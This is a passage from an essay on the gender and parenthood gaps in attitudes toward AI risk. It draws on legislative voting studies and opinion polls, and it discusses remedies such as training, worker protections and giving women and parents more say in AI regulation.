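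Environmental risk is closer to AI risk, but the studies of it are less conclusive. Per Fredriksson and Le Wang (2011) found that women in the US House voted for stricter environmental policies than men did. Comparing 91 countries, Astghik Mavisakalyan and Yashar Tarverdi (2019) found that those with more women in parliament had stricter climate policies. Voters who elect women may also care more about the environment, and statistical adjustments cannot fully rule this out.

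The gender gap in perceived risk seems to exist among elected politicians too. Aksel Sundström and Aaron McCright (2016) found that women were more opposed to nuclear power than men among both Swedish citizens and Swedish municipal politicians. If AI is similar, women in office may be warier of it than their male colleagues, just as women experts are warier than male experts.

Lisa Bryant and Julia Marin Hellwege (2019) found that mothers in Congress were more likely than other congresswomen to introduce bills on children and families. Those bills show what the mothers chose to work on, but not how dangerous they thought anything was. Because the sex of a child is a matter of chance, Ebonya Washington (2008) compared members of Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights.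 A later study by Mia Costa and colleagues found no such effect in more recent Congresses, perhaps because members now vote more closely with their party.

There appears to be no comparable research on AI legislation. The vote on the GUARD Act cannot show whether these groups differ, because it was unanimous. The bill's lead sponsors include Senator Katie Britt, a mother of two, but also Hawley and Blumenthal, who are fathers. A study of AI legislation would need to examine bills that divided legislators and compare women with men, or parents with non-parents, within the same party.

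### The dispute over remedies

People who see the gender gap as a problem disagree about what the problem is. If women are missing out on a useful technology, the natural remedy is to help them use it. According to Park's figures, women had almost caught up with men in chatbot use by 2026 but were still more negative about AI's future. More training could still help women whose jobs depend on AI skills, but it would be a poor way to reduce demand for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had regulated AI too little, so most non-users would still want more regulation even if they all became heavy users and adopted heavy users' views.

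If women's concerns are reasonable, reducing the harms makes more sense than changing women's minds. The experiment on employers supports this approach, since women were as supportive as men when job gains were certain. Governments cannot guarantee job gains, but they can make losses less painful through retraining or unemployment insurance. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that safeguards can change opinions. In that poll, 57% of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included safety standards and worker protections. Those figures cover all voters, so they do not show whether safeguards would narrow the gender gap.

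A third approach is to give women more say. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues warn in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* that policies that leave out women's perspectives could perpetuate inequality at work and in society. Equal numbers of women and men among AI experts would not make experts' views match the public's, but people can have a right to take part in decisions that affect them even if their participation doesn't change the outcome.

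Giving parents more say would not settle what rules to make. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to another child-safety bill because it would impose one approach on families that differ. A regulator that reserved a seat for a parent would still have to choose between a parent who wants chatbots kept away from all minors and one who wants to decide for their own children.
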